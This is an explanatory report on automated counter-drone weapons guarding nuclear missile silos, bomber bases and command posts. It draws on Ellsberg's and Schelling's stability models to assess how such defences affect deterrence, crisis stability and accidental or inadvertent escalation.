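# Autonomous weapons around nuclear forces: effects on deterrence, crisis stability and accidental escalation

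## How are nuclear forces controlled, and what makes a crisis stable?

Autonomous weapons around nuclear forces are guns, missiles and interceptor drones that can detect and attack an intruder without a person choosing each target. They are placed, often alongside automated jammers, at the missile fields, bomber bases, submarine ports and command posts where a state keeps or commands its nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states have guarded such sites with fences, troops and air defences since the 1950s, but cheap drones have made these sites harder to protect. In June 2025, Ukraine used small drones launched from inside Russia to destroy or damage long-range bombers on their own airfields.

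Strategists disagree about whether automated defences make a nuclear crisis more or less dangerous. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, and defences that protect bombers and missiles help preserve it. But these defences can also fire at the wrong target during a crisis, and a frightened government could mistake the shot for the start of a war. How much each effect matters depends on how states control their nuclear weapons and what would tempt a government to use them first.

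### From sensor to launch crew

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, command posts, communication links, people and procedures that a state uses to warn of attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Outsiders know the American system best.

US warning of a missile attack begins with satellites whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a rising missile within about a minute. Ground radars detect the missile several minutes later, once it climbs above their horizon, and provide a second reading based on a different physical principle. Officers at a warning centre in Colorado compare the readings, check for faults or test launches, and report how confident they are that an attack is under way. If they think it may be real, senior commanders and the president join a conference call.

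In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use, a policy known as sole authority. Presidents have consulted advisers without always following them, and mishaps have weakened the command system, according to *A Sobering Duty*, a report on successive administrations republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). Once the president has chosen a response and proved their identity with a code, officers at a command post turn the order into a short coded message. The usual post is in the Pentagon, with backups underground in Nebraska and aboard aircraft in case the Pentagon is destroyed. The message travels by cable, satellite and radio, including very low frequencies that reach submerged submarines. In a missile bunker, two officers check it against codes in their safe and turn their keys together.

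The whole sequence has to fit within a missile's flight time, which is about thirty minutes from Russia to the United States and perhaps fifteen from a submarine near the coast. Detection, assessment and transmission take up part of that time, so the president may have ten minutes or less to decide.

Because the links depend on one another, slowing one can matter almost as much as destroying it. An attacker trying to disarm an opponent would gain from delaying the opponent's warning or orders while other weapons hit its missiles. Strikes that only degrade the system may therefore look like the start of a disarming attack, the central worry in the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability*. This worry is greater when the same radar or satellite serves both nuclear and conventional forces, an arrangement specialists call entanglement.

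### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must fire whenever the proper authority orders it and must never fire otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never problem, and nearly everything in a command system trades one half of it against the other. If a government lets commanders in the field use weapons without asking, the weapons will probably still work after the capital has fallen, but a nervous or rebellious officer can use them too. If a government demands codes, several signatures and separate storage, it guards against that officer and takes the chance that its weapons will sit useless when the order cannot get through. (The designers of an automated gun meet a smaller version of the same trade-off: it should always stop the drone and never hit the airliner.)

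Positive control is the set of measures that make nuclear weapons usable on order, and negative control is the set that prevents any other use. The best-known negative control is the permissive action link, a lock inside the weapon that needs a code and allows only a few tries. It delays unauthorized use, though a determined holder could in principle get round it. A state that leans towards negative control has *assertive* command, and its force fails safe, meaning that the weapons can't be fired if the leader is cut off. A state that leans towards positive control has *delegative* command, and its force fails deadly, since the people holding the weapons can still fire them. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a partly mechanical system that could pass on launch orders if the leadership died.

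Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that the American command network was far easier to destroy than the weapons it served, so planners could learn little from counting surviving warheads about whether anyone could order them to fire. Paul Bracken, in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), described the president in a severe crisis less as the trigger of the nuclear force than as its safety catch, holding back many other triggers that alert measures had already loosened.

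Bracken's account implies that control changes during a crisis, and later scholars built on that idea. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (2019), Narang dropped his earlier book's fixed division of states into assertive and delegative. He argued that every state eventually gives the people who hold its nuclear weapons the ability to use them, which is different from the authority to use them, and that the useful question is when. The United States did so in peacetime during the Cold War, when its submarine crews could have fired without further word from Washington. British submarine crews can do the same today. Narang thought Pakistan and North Korea would probably do it early in a crisis, for fear of losing communications, and that China would wait until very late, perhaps until after a nuclear attack.

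Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, also sorted the dangers by when delegation happens. Delegation in peacetime carries a standing risk of accident and unauthorised use. Delegation early in a crisis, which Arceneaux calls conditional control, is in some ways worse. Crews assemble weapons and commanders gain influence over decisions just when information is poorest, and the opponent sees this activity and may take it for preparation to attack. Assertive control, with late delegation, is the least alarming arrangement for other states, but the state that adopts it may lose its weapons or communications before it can respond.

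States hide their command systems, so scholars infer most of what they write about them from doctrine, force structure and fragments of testimony, as Narang acknowledges. It still seems safe to infer that a state with assertive control has the most to gain from guarding its depots and command links well, because it relies most heavily on their survival, and that a state that delegates early will have armed crews spread across the countryside by the time anyone is shooting at drones. A mistaken engagement there would happen close to people who can launch nuclear weapons.

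### Launching on warning, or storing the warheads

Missiles in silos sit at fixed locations that an opponent knows. A state that fears losing them can adopt launch on warning, which means launching while the attacking warheads are still in flight. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) explains that the United States built this ability so that it could respond before it lost most of its forces, their command system and even the president. Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considers the arrangement fraught and proposes also giving presidents the option of a delayed response. Russia has a similar ability, and its deterrence policy, published in 2020 and revised in 2024, lists reliable data on a ballistic missile attack among the conditions for nuclear use. Both countries keep silo missiles ready,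 with warheads mounted and crews on duty day and night.

Other states have kept warheads apart from launchers. Pakistan is thought to store components separately in peacetime. South Africa, which built six weapons before giving them up, went furthest by keeping them in pieces, and assembling one required political, military and scientific representatives. Until recently most analysts, including Narang and Arceneaux, described China as keeping warheads and launchers apart too. Pentagon reports have since described China loading missiles into new silos and building the satellites and radars needed for launch on warning, so the older description no longer fits the whole force. Russia keeps warheads off its short-range systems in peacetime but not off its intercontinental missiles on alert, so Arceneaux's statement that it keeps them off its ballistic missiles is only partly right.

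Where missiles are ready to launch on warning, a false alarm could become a nuclear war in under half an hour. Where warheads are kept in storage, a false alarm outside a crisis does little harm, because nobody can launch at once. The danger comes later, when a frightened government moves its warheads to the launchers. The convoys and open depots alarm an opponent and give it a brief chance to strike. The government also has more to guard at that point.

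### Stability and the kinds of escalation

Governments often use the phrase "strategic stability" but seldom define it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), the main text of the 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review uses "stable", "stability" and "instability" 49 times without a definition, mostly in the narrow sense that neither side has a reason to strike first. Other writers use the phrase more broadly to mean an absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, or good relations generally.

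The term "strategic stability" is more useful in its narrower sense, the condition in which nuclear-armed states have no incentive to start a nuclear war. Its core is crisis stability, which means that neither side gains by striking first, even in a severe crisis. Two states may have no reason for war in an ordinary year and still lack crisis stability, because their forces are so exposed that each would rather strike first once war looks likely.

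Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (2025) use the standard division of escalation into three kinds. *Deliberate* escalation is what a government intends, such as a nuclear strike on an airfield to force an enemy to stop. *Inadvertent* escalation happens when a government acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on its opponent. For example, it might bomb a radar to clear a path for its aircraft, unaware that its opponent relies on the radar for warning of a nuclear attack. *Accidental* escalation comes from a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised act.

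Autonomous defences can blur the line between accidental and inadvertent escalation. If an automated gun mistakes a friendly aircraft for a drone and shoots it down, that is an accident. If the gun shoots down a foreign reconnaissance drone as its owners intended, and the foreign government takes the loss as an attempt to blind it before an attack, the escalation is inadvertent. Better target recognition would help with the first case but not the second.

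### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A government that wants peace may still strike first if it fears an attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could fall victim to their expectations of each other. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) opens the argument with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly. But either may shoot simply because they think the other is about to, or that the other expects them to.

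Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND economist, supplied the simplest arithmetic. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, asked how sure a government would have to be of an enemy strike before striking first looked better than waiting. Ellsberg called this probability the "critical risk". Let a leader expect to lose L1 by striking first, because some enemy weapons survive and retaliate, and L2 if the enemy strikes first. Suppose that peace costs nothing. If the probability of an enemy attack is p, waiting has an expected loss of p × L2. Striking has a loss of L1 whatever the enemy was planning. The leader gains by striking once p × L2 exceeds L1, that is, once

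p > L1 / L2.

With invented figures of 60 for the loss from striking first (L1) and 100 for the loss from being struck first, the threshold is 0.6. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 50 per cent expects to lose 50 by waiting and 60 by striking, and so waits. At 70 per cent, the expected loss from waiting rises to 70, and the leader strikes. If the enemy protects its forces better, with harder silos or more submarines at sea, more of its weapons would survive a first strike, and L1 might rise to 95. The threshold would then be 0.95, so the leader would have to be almost certain of an attack before striking made sense. A state that protects its own forces therefore gives the other side a reason to wait.

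A government that is losing a conventional war, or expects to, no longer treats its loss without a nuclear attack as zero. If it expects that loss to be L0, Ellsberg's formula becomes (L1 − L0) / (L2 − L0), with the following results.

| Situation | L0 | L1 | L2 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy forces exposed, peace costs nothing | 0 | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Enemy forces well protected, peace costs nothing | 0 | 95 | 100 | 0.95 |
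| Enemy forces exposed, losing a conventional war | 40 | 60 | 100 | 0.33 |
| Enemy forces well protected, losing a conventional war | 40 | 95 | 100 | 0.92 |

With exposed forces, the losing war cuts the threshold nearly in half. With protected forces it hardly moves.

The same calculation applies to a decision to launch on warning. If the warning is false, the "retaliation" is a first strike. Suppose that a warning system reports 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of quiet days (real systems do much better, but the logic is the same). A leader who thought the chance of attack that day was one in a thousand should, after an alarm, put it at about 9 per cent. In a crisis, a leader who already put the chance at 5 per cent should raise it to about 84 per cent after an alarm from the same system. That is well above a threshold of 0.6 but below one of 0.95.

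Schelling set out to show that such fears feed on each other, but found in his model that their interaction either adds nothing to the risk of war or makes war certain. He gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. He then supposed that each side had some known chance of attacking by mistake or madness, and that both otherwise calculated their best move. If that chance is 0.2 on each side, both hold back, so the fear adds no further risk. If it exceeds 0.5 on either side, the other side does better to attack, and the first, knowing this, attacks too.

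The climb appears when Schelling adds an imperfect warning system. Any such system can miss a real attack or take a seagull for a bomber, and for a given outlay, fewer misses mean more false alarms. A government that grows more afraid therefore lowers the standard of evidence on which it will act. That makes a mistaken attack on its part more likely, which gives the other government cause to lower its own standard. Suppose that each side answers every one-point rise in the other's chance of a mistaken attack with a rise of half a point. An initial one-point rise then settles at about 1.33 points on one side and 0.67 on the other. If each answers with 1.1 points, the process never settles. (It can also run the other way, Schelling noted: an opponent with a sharper warning system is harder to surprise, which makes surprise less worth trying.)

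Both sides would be better off if their systems waited longer before firing, but Schelling saw that they would struggle to agree on this because it is hard to verify. An inspector can see a radar, but not how long its owner will wait to be sure an attack is real. The engagement settings of an automated defence are just as hard to see from outside. Two such defences facing each other closely resemble Schelling's example of two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building, each ready to shoot on sight.

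The kind of weapon matters as well as the number. Ellsberg's example was the American plan to put unprotected, slow-to-launch missiles in Europe. They would have made an American first strike more damaging but added little to retaliation, since Soviet missiles could have destroyed them on the ground. The Soviet Union would have had more to lose by waiting, so its critical risk would have fallen. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling wanted the opposite, a force that need not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

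Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general, and two RAND colleagues later used these ideas to grade whole arsenals. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler 1988) compares how badly a side would fare if it struck first with how badly it could fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike. It defines first-strike stability as a situation in which neither superpower perceives the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis. RAND published a fuller version, *First-Strike Stability*, in 1989. The method applies Ellsberg's comparison to both sides and to actual types of forces and basing. Dividing the outcome of striking first by the outcome of waiting gives a ratio for each side, and multiplying the two ratios gives a single index. The index is 0.36 if both ratios are 0.6 and about 0.90 if both are 0.95. At 1, neither side gains anything by going first.

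Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of 1988. They also found that cutting the number of weapons alone did little for stability and could harm it, because the types of weapons and how they were based mattered more. Defending missiles raises the enemy's L1, its expected loss if it strikes first. Defending a whole country against missiles lowers that country's own L1, since fewer retaliating warheads would get through, and can make striking first look less damaging. Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that a modest missile defence, enough to stop an accidental launch or a small third country's attack, need not have this effect, but that the first phase of the planned American system seemed to go beyond that level.

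None of this predicts what a particular leader would do. Davis (1989), in the RAND study *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, held that leaders might strike first out of desperation and fatalism, even without a calculation that favoured it. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review* reports that the contributors find the assumption of rational leaders untenable and expect short deadlines to push people towards mental shortcuts. They also expect states that feel newly vulnerable to adopt launch on warning or to delegate authority in advance. The thresholds are best read as showing what makes striking first more or less tempting. Exposed forces and short deadlines make it more tempting and protected forces make it less so, for leaders who reason well and probably for those who reason badly.

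### Degrees of autonomy

Automated defences described as "autonomous" differ in how much they leave to people, and they behave very differently in a crisis. The clearest way to tell them apart is by who picks the target and who approves the attack.

| Who picks the target | Who approves the attack | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A person | A driver sees a deer on the road and brakes |
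| A machine | A person, each time | A bank's software flags an odd payment and a clerk decides whether to block it |
| A machine | Nobody, though a person can stop it | A watch detects a fall and calls an ambulance after a countdown, unless the wearer cancels |
| A machine | Nobody, and nobody could step in | An airbag inflates in a crash |

Specialists often describe the second row as a human "in the loop", the third as a human "on the loop" and the fourth as a human "out of the loop". An autonomous weapon, usually defined as one that selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one, belongs to the third or fourth row. Even in those rows, people decide where to put the weapon, when to switch it on and what counts as a target. The same gun may also move between rows. Its operator might approve every shot on a quiet day, but let it fire unless stopped when a swarm approaches.

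An operator who has only two seconds to intervene cannot meaningfully supervise a system. Requiring human approval can also become a weak check because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. An operator who has approved four hundred correct alerts may not look closely at the next one.

By Chernavskikh and Palayer's count, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they intend to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those statements cover only the nuclear weapons themselves, so each government can still decide which row of the table applies to the guns and jammers around them.

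## Which automated weapons guard nuclear forces now?

Nearly every weapon publicly known to guard a nuclear site today leaves the decision to fire with a person. Machines search, track and sometimes aim, and then an operator, a vehicle crew or a guard with a rifle decides whether to shoot. The clearest exception is a Russian gun at missile silos that reportedly has an automatic mode, but all accounts of that mode go back to one journalist's Telegram post.

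Most public information about these weapons concerns Russia and the United States, and much of it is what their officials choose to disclose. US Northern Command, which coordinates counter-drone defence on American territory, refuses to name the bases where it has placed its equipment. Russian officials announce trials more readily than results. The table lists the systems that public accounts describe in enough detail to classify.

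| What it protects | System | What it can attack | Who picks the target | Who approves | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian silos | Pop-up sentry turret | People, vehicles, slow low-flying aircraft | Radar points a camera, operator identifies | Operator | Passed trials in 2016, probably fielded |
| Russian silos | Dym-2, an 80-barrel gun | People, reportedly drones | Operator, or the machine in automatic mode | Operator, or apparently nobody in automatic mode | Reportedly fielded |
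| Russian missile sites and mobile launchers | Armed robot vehicle | People, vehicles | Operator, or the machine in automatic mode | Unclear | Tested 2014–2016 |
| Russian mobile launchers | Typhoon-M escort vehicle | People, light vehicles | Crew | Crew | Fielded |
| Russian missile units | Strike drones | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Announced in 2025 |
| US strategic bases | Northern Command's counter-drone kit | Small drones | Software detects and tracks | Personnel, by unpublished rules | Fielded, used in February 2026 |
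| US missile fields | Computerised rifle sights | Small drones, people | Guard | Guard | Guards trained with them in May 2026 |

### Missile silos

Russia has gone furthest in putting remotely operated guns beside its silos. From 2014 to 2016 its Strategic Missile Forces, the branch that operates long-range land-based missiles, tested a robot vehicle and a turret fixed in the ground. Press reports often confused the two.

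The Moscow Times reported in 2014 that the first system, a vehicle, weighed 900 kilograms, carried a 12.7 mm machine gun, and could reach 45 kilometres an hour and wait on standby for a week. Dmitry Andreyev, a spokesman, called it a "remote-controlled firing system" and expected it to guard launch sites by 2020. The force also planned to train its own robot operators at a military academy near Moscow. The Moscow Times' *Russian Battle Robots Near Testing for Military Use* (2015) cited Andreyev on preparations for trials of mobile and stationary systems in the Astrakhan region.

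In March 2016, according to the state news agency TASS, Russia's defence ministry announced that a missile unit from Irkutsk would take part in a field test of a mobile robot, partly to see whether its weapon module could track drones. The ministry did not name the robot, but it may have been a version of the Platform-M, which carries a Kalashnikov rifle and four grenade launchers, according to The Diplomat's *Russia to Test New Mobile Robot at Upcoming Strategic Missile Force Drill*. That autumn, The Moscow Times' *Russian Rocket Troops Get Heavily Armed Robot* (2016) quoted Evgeny Shchelkanov, the missile force's head of combat training, as saying that testing of one such system had finished. He described a small tractor with machine guns and an automatic grenade launcher. These descriptions don't match, so the force probably tried more than one prototype.

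It is also uncertain how far the robot could act alone. TASS wrote that it could destroy targets in "the automatic and semi-automatic mode", terms that on an ordinary gun describe only how fast it fires. But in a statement carried by the regional newspaper Областная газета (*Российские ракеты будут защищать при помощи боевых роботов*, 2016), the ministry applied them to aiming, tracking and hitting targets, so it was probably claiming some autonomy in attack. It did not say whether an operator first had to consent.

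The robot vehicle seems never to have entered service. In November 2016 the ministry said that researchers had worked out how it could guard mobile missile launchers, but that launcher units would receive a crewed vehicle for the time being. The 2020 target has passed, and accounts of missile exercises in 2025 and 2026 describe helicopters and reconnaissance drones providing security but mention no armed robots.

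The fixed turret did better, passing military trials in 2016 at Kozelsk, a missile field south-west of Moscow. Army Recognition's *Russian Strategic Missile Force has tested new armed silo robot* (2016) gives its range as up to 400 metres and describes it as remotely controlled by an operator. The turret sits in a concrete housing and rises when someone activates it. According to The War Zone's *Russia's Unmanned Missile Silo Sentry Is Right out of the Game "Contra"*, radar detects movement and a camera turns towards it. A person then looks at the picture, decides what it shows and presses the trigger. The turret's designer said that during testing it filmed a man sawing through an electric cable, and that staff sent a team to catch him instead of firing.

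Satellite photographs suggest that Russia went on to install turrets of some kind. Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, found new gun turrets in 2018 images of Kozelsk, at two silos under reconstruction and at the launch control centre. Images taken from above can't show who controls a turret or whether it is the model from the 2016 trials. In May 2025 the Danish outlet Danwatch and the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published findings from a large leak of Russian military building contracts. Meduza's *Behind closed blast doors* (2025) summarises the documents as showing fences, sensors and alarms at rebuilt missile bases, and does not mention guns. Sandboxx's *Russian nuclear bases exposed in enormous intelligence leak*, relying on satellite imagery, adds remote-controlled machine guns, automatic grenade launchers and air defences at two bases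 near Yasny, in the Orenburg region. (An "automatic" grenade launcher is one that reloads itself.)

The report that comes closest to describing an autonomous weapon dates from June 2026, when the Russian war correspondent Alexander Rogatkin published footage of the Dym-2. This module has 80 barrels of 5.45 mm calibre and fires volleys of ten rounds. Lenta.ru's *Журналист рассказал о «свинцовом облаке» для защиты ядерных ракет* (2026) repeats Rogatkin's account that the module can work automatically or under an operator, who can control 16 of them from up to five kilometres away. www1.ru's *80-barrel machine gun complex for RSF positions protection* (2026) gives its range against intruders as 150 metres and says it has loudspeakers to warn them and recorders that log the operator's actions.

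The Dym-2 differs from the 2016 turret, which had grenade launchers and a longer range. The reports do not explain what "automatically" covers. It might mean that the module picks a target and fires without human approval, or that it tracks a target by itself after an operator has chosen one. The loudspeakers and the log are consistent with a weapon that its owners expect people to supervise. Even if the module can pick targets and fire without approval, the reports do not show that units keep the automatic mode switched on.

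American silos depend much more on people. Armed patrols drive between the launch sites in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming, and helicopters bring reinforcements. The Air Force is now training these guards to counter drones. In May 2026 guards from the missile fields spent two days at Camp Guernsey in Wyoming shooting at balloons hung from a small drone. Richmond (2026), in *AFGSC, JIATF-401 conduct multi-command C-sUAS qualification at Camp Guernsey*, identifies the equipment as the X4 and the SMASH 2000L, which the War Department's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Conducts Multicommand Counter-UAS Qualification* (2026) describes as advanced target acquisition systems for small arms. The SMASH is a computerised rifle sight. The shooter picks a target and holds the trigger, and the sight times the shot for when it is likely to hit.

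In August 2025 the Pentagon set up the task force that ran the training and made it responsible for getting counter-drone equipment to units quickly. An Air Force colonel at the event called the system "a game changer". Neither account gives hit rates or the number of guards who now carry the sights on ordinary duty.

### Mobile launchers

Russia also keeps long-range missiles on trucks, which leave their garrisons and hide in forests. Their main protection is that an opponent doesn't know where they are. An escort has to spot saboteurs or drones early, ideally without drawing attention to the convoy.

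The Typhoon-M, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle, guards Russian units with the Yars missile. It carries a crew, a ground radar, night-vision equipment and a small Eleron surveillance drone. The War Zone's *Russia's Counter-Sabotage Vehicle Guards the Country's Mobile ICBMs* describes a remotely operated roof turret with a 7.62 mm machine gun for self-defence. The crew can operate the gun from under armour, but they choose the target and fire. According to Shephard Media's *Russia protects strategic missiles*, Russia's missile force received 14 of the vehicles in 2016 and expected 12 more in 2017.

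Since then most of the growth has been in drones. In December 2025 Army Recognition's *Russia drills deployment of mobile RS-24 Yars nuclear missiles across Siberia* (2025) described Eleron drones watching the launchers' routes. The force's commander, Sergey Karakayev, said that month that its drone fleet had more than doubled during the year and that it had formed an Unmanned Systems Service to train specialists. He gave no totals, so the fleet may still be small. TASS's *Russia's Strategic Missile Forces to be equipped with modern UAVs* (2025) also quotes him on plans for drones that could carry out strikes as well as reconnaissance. Armed drones flying over a missile convoy could attack a suspected threat several kilometres away, well beyond the range of the Typhoon-M's machine gun.

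Exercises have changed too. Reuters' *Russian nuclear missile forces hold drills in Siberia* (2026) reported that crews practised camouflage and concealed movement in April 2026. *«Ярс» учится выживать*, an account of the same drills on the Russian military site Topwar.ru, adds that the mock enemy attacked the launchers with drones, and that the guards used their own aircraft and drones to find saboteurs before the convoys arrived. It also mentions smoke screens for hiding the vehicles, but describes no weapon that fired by itself.

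### Bomber bases

Bombers parked in the open are easier to damage than missiles in concrete silos, as Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields showed in June 2025. In March 2026 the United States had its own scare at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, home to a wing of nuclear-capable B-52s.

On 9 March the base ordered people to take shelter after drones appeared, and lifted the order later that day. Altman (2026), in *U.S. Battled Drone Incursions Over Key Bases At Home*, relays an ABC News report on a confidential briefing paper dated 15 March. According to the paper, security forces saw several waves of 12 to 15 drones that week over sensitive areas, including the flight line where the bombers stand. It reported that the drones had long-range control links, used signals unlike those of commercial drones and resisted jamming. They flew with their lights on, which the paper described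 as a sign that the operators may have been testing the base's response.

The base has confirmed less. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drones Incursions Over B-52 Base Spark Concern* reports that it confirmed "multiple unauthorized incursions", but the bomber wing would not discuss the number of drones or whether it had used any weapon against them. Nobody has publicly identified the operators. Altman notes no known connection to Operation Epic Fury, the US bombing campaign against Iran that had begun on 28 February. According to the briefing paper, the base had to close its flight line while drones were overhead, and the drones endangered aircraft already in the air.

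Northern Command can respond to such incidents with a "fly-away kit", a set of sensors and weapons that it can send to a base within 24 hours. According to Altman, the version made by Anduril, an American defence company, detects and tracks small drones, jams their radio control and can send up interceptor drones to hit them. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* says that the kit also includes lasers, but notes that officials have not specified its technologies. The command rehearsed a rapid deployment in October 2025 at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, which has bombers and runs a missile field.

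Its first publicly known use at a strategic site came at the end of February 2026, in the opening hours of the Iran campaign. General Gregory Guillot, the head of Northern Command, told the Senate in writing that a kit had "successfully detected and defeated" small drones over a strategic installation. The command would not name the site. A spokesperson said that there had been several incursions and that personnel had used the "jamming protocol". That suggests people decided to jam, but it is unclear whether they approved each target or only switched the jammer on. A jammer affects every receiver on its frequencies, so operators may not have to select individual drones.

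Guillot also told senators that the military now defeats about a quarter of the drones it detects over its installations, up from almost none a year earlier. The figure covers military bases in general, and the rate at nuclear bases may be higher or lower. Guillot said better sensors explain part of the rise in detections. Only one kit was in service in March 2026, with two more due in April, so most bases relied on the equipment they already had.

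### Submarine ports, warhead stores and command posts

A missile submarine relies on hiding while on patrol, but in port it is as exposed as a parked bomber. In December 2025 guards at Île Longue, the home port of the French missile submarines, reported drones overhead and responded with counter-drone equipment. Prosecutors later said that nobody had brought down a drone or identified a pilot. Guillot listed submarines, silos and aircraft among the assets that US Northern Command watches most closely, but did not say which defences the submarines' ports have.

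Some of the drone reports in Europe concern Kleine Brogel air base in Belgium and Volkel air base in the Netherlands, where analysts believe American nuclear bombs are stored in underground vaults. Belgium's defence minister reported drones over Kleine Brogel in early November 2025. Later that month Dutch troops fired at drones over Volkel and recovered none. A British base hosting US bombers had a similar incident in 2024, according to *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, and American bases in Germany have also reported drones. Some European sightings from this period turned out to be ordinary aircraft, so the number of real intrusions is uncertain. In the Dutch and French cases, people made the decision to respond.

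It is unclear whether remote-controlled guns protect Russian warhead stores. The New Times, a Russian magazine, cites the Danwatch investigation in reporting that Russia stores nuclear weapons at 11 sites protected by remote-controlled machine guns and grenade launchers. But Meduza's summary of the same investigation describes the 11 sites as places from which Russia can launch missiles. If Meduza is right, the guns protect missile bases, and the report is not evidence of guns at Russia's separate warhead depots. For command posts, the best evidence is the turret that Kristensen saw at the Kozelsk launch control centre, from which crews would fire a whole regiment's missiles.

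China, India and Pakistan disclose much less. China showed counter-drone guns, lasers and microwave weapons at a parade in September 2025, but this does not show which of them, if any, are deployed at its silos. Pakistani officials describe their nuclear security mainly in terms of people, with a dedicated force of more than 20,000.

### Authority to shoot at a drone

A US base commander needs legal permission to use a weapon against a drone. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying an aircraft is a federal crime. Intercepting or jamming a drone's signals can break other laws. In 2016 Congress made an exception for certain military sites, in section 130i of Title 10 of the US Code, and it has since amended that section.

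The section allows the armed forces to track a drone without its operator's consent, warn the operator, disrupt or take over its controls, confiscate it, and use "reasonable force" to disable or destroy it. It applies to sites that the defence secretary designates because of their missions. The original list of missions included nuclear deterrence, which covered nuclear command and control and the systems that warn of missile attack. The military also has to coordinate with the civil aviation authorities, because a jammer or a stray bullet can endanger airliners.

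Nearly ten years before the March incursions, Congress had permitted the destruction of threatening drones to protect missions like Barksdale's. The base's commander still had to judge whether the drones posed a threat, as the law requires, and needed equipment that would work against them without endangering the base's own aircraft. The law gives these powers to service members and civilian staff with protective duties, but does not specify whether they must choose each target themselves or may let a machine do it.

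### What pushes towards autonomy

One practical reason for defenders to hand more of the decision to machines is the number of drones. If an operator needs ten seconds to look at each target and approve an attack, fifteen drones, the size of the larger waves at Barksdale, would take two and a half minutes. In that time a small commercial drone flying at 50 kilometres an hour covers about two kilometres. Wartime attacks are much larger. The Mitchell Institute (2026), an American airpower research centre, counts 741 Russian drones launched at Ukraine on a single day in July 2025, and puts the price of the simplest attack drones at about $400. Its paper concerns air bases abroad, and no nuclear site has faced anything on that scale.

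Faster drones leave even less time to decide. A gun with a range of 400 metres has about 29 seconds to deal with a drone approaching at 50 kilometres an hour, and about six seconds at 250, the speed the Mitchell Institute gives for long-range attack drones. With a range of 150 metres, the times fall to about 11 seconds and two. Two seconds is too short for meaningful supervision, and someone responsible for 16 guns may not be looking at the right one. Longer-range sensors would restore some of that time, although the institute notes that small, slow drones are hard to detect early and easy to confuse with birds.

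If the defender's jammer has no effect, the remaining options are mostly guns, lasers and interceptor drones, and a mistake with these does more physical damage than a mistake with a jammer. Jamming can also cut a remotely operated weapon's link to its operator. Colonel Vasiliy Yelistratov, who headed artificial intelligence development at the Russian defence ministry, said in August 2024 that remote-controlled systems worked poorly under electronic warfare and that developers were therefore making them autonomous. This applies most to mobile robots and drones. A gun beside a silo can have a buried cable, so jamming gives its owner less reason to remove the operator.

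*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. That was an attack drone in Ukraine, where commanders accept risks that they might not take near their own nuclear missiles. Russian doctrine doesn't settle whether they would. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021) found that Russian planners had not said precisely how much autonomy they wanted, and that they expected it to develop gradually and at different rates for moving, observing and attacking.

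Adding trained people is another possible response, alongside more machine autonomy. The Mitchell Institute wants sensors and weapons linked through a single operations centre at each base, with more trained people there, including air battle managers and weapons directors. An automatic gun at a bomber base could easily hit the wrong thing, because the base's own aircraft are taking off and landing and there is often a town nearby. A silo stands inside a fenced and forbidden area where almost anything that moves without permission is suspect. If states do let guns choose their own targets around nuclear forces, the most likely place to start is at silos, which the Dym-2 is meant to protect.

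## Can better guarded nuclear forces make a crisis calmer?

Well-protected nuclear forces give both their owner and its opponent a reason to wait. A state that expects its bombers, launchers and command posts to survive has less reason to fear an attack. It can wait for better information before launching anything and keep launch authority in the capital instead of giving it to commanders in the field.

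### What the guards add

Ellsberg's threshold gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose a state could retaliate with missiles and bombers. Its opponent expects a loss of 60 from the missiles that survive a first strike, and another 20 from the bombers if they survive. The opponent's loss from being struck first would be 100. Its expected loss from striking first (L1) is 60 if drones can destroy the bombers on the ground, and 80 if guards stop the drones. These figures are invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them.

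| Opponent's situation | Threshold, bombers exposed | Threshold, bombers guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Peace costs nothing | 60 / 100 = 0.60 | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |
| Losing a conventional war (L0 = 40) | 20 / 60 = 0.33 | 40 / 60 = 0.67 |

For an opponent that is losing a conventional war, the guards double how likely its leader must think an attack is before striking, from one in three to two in three.

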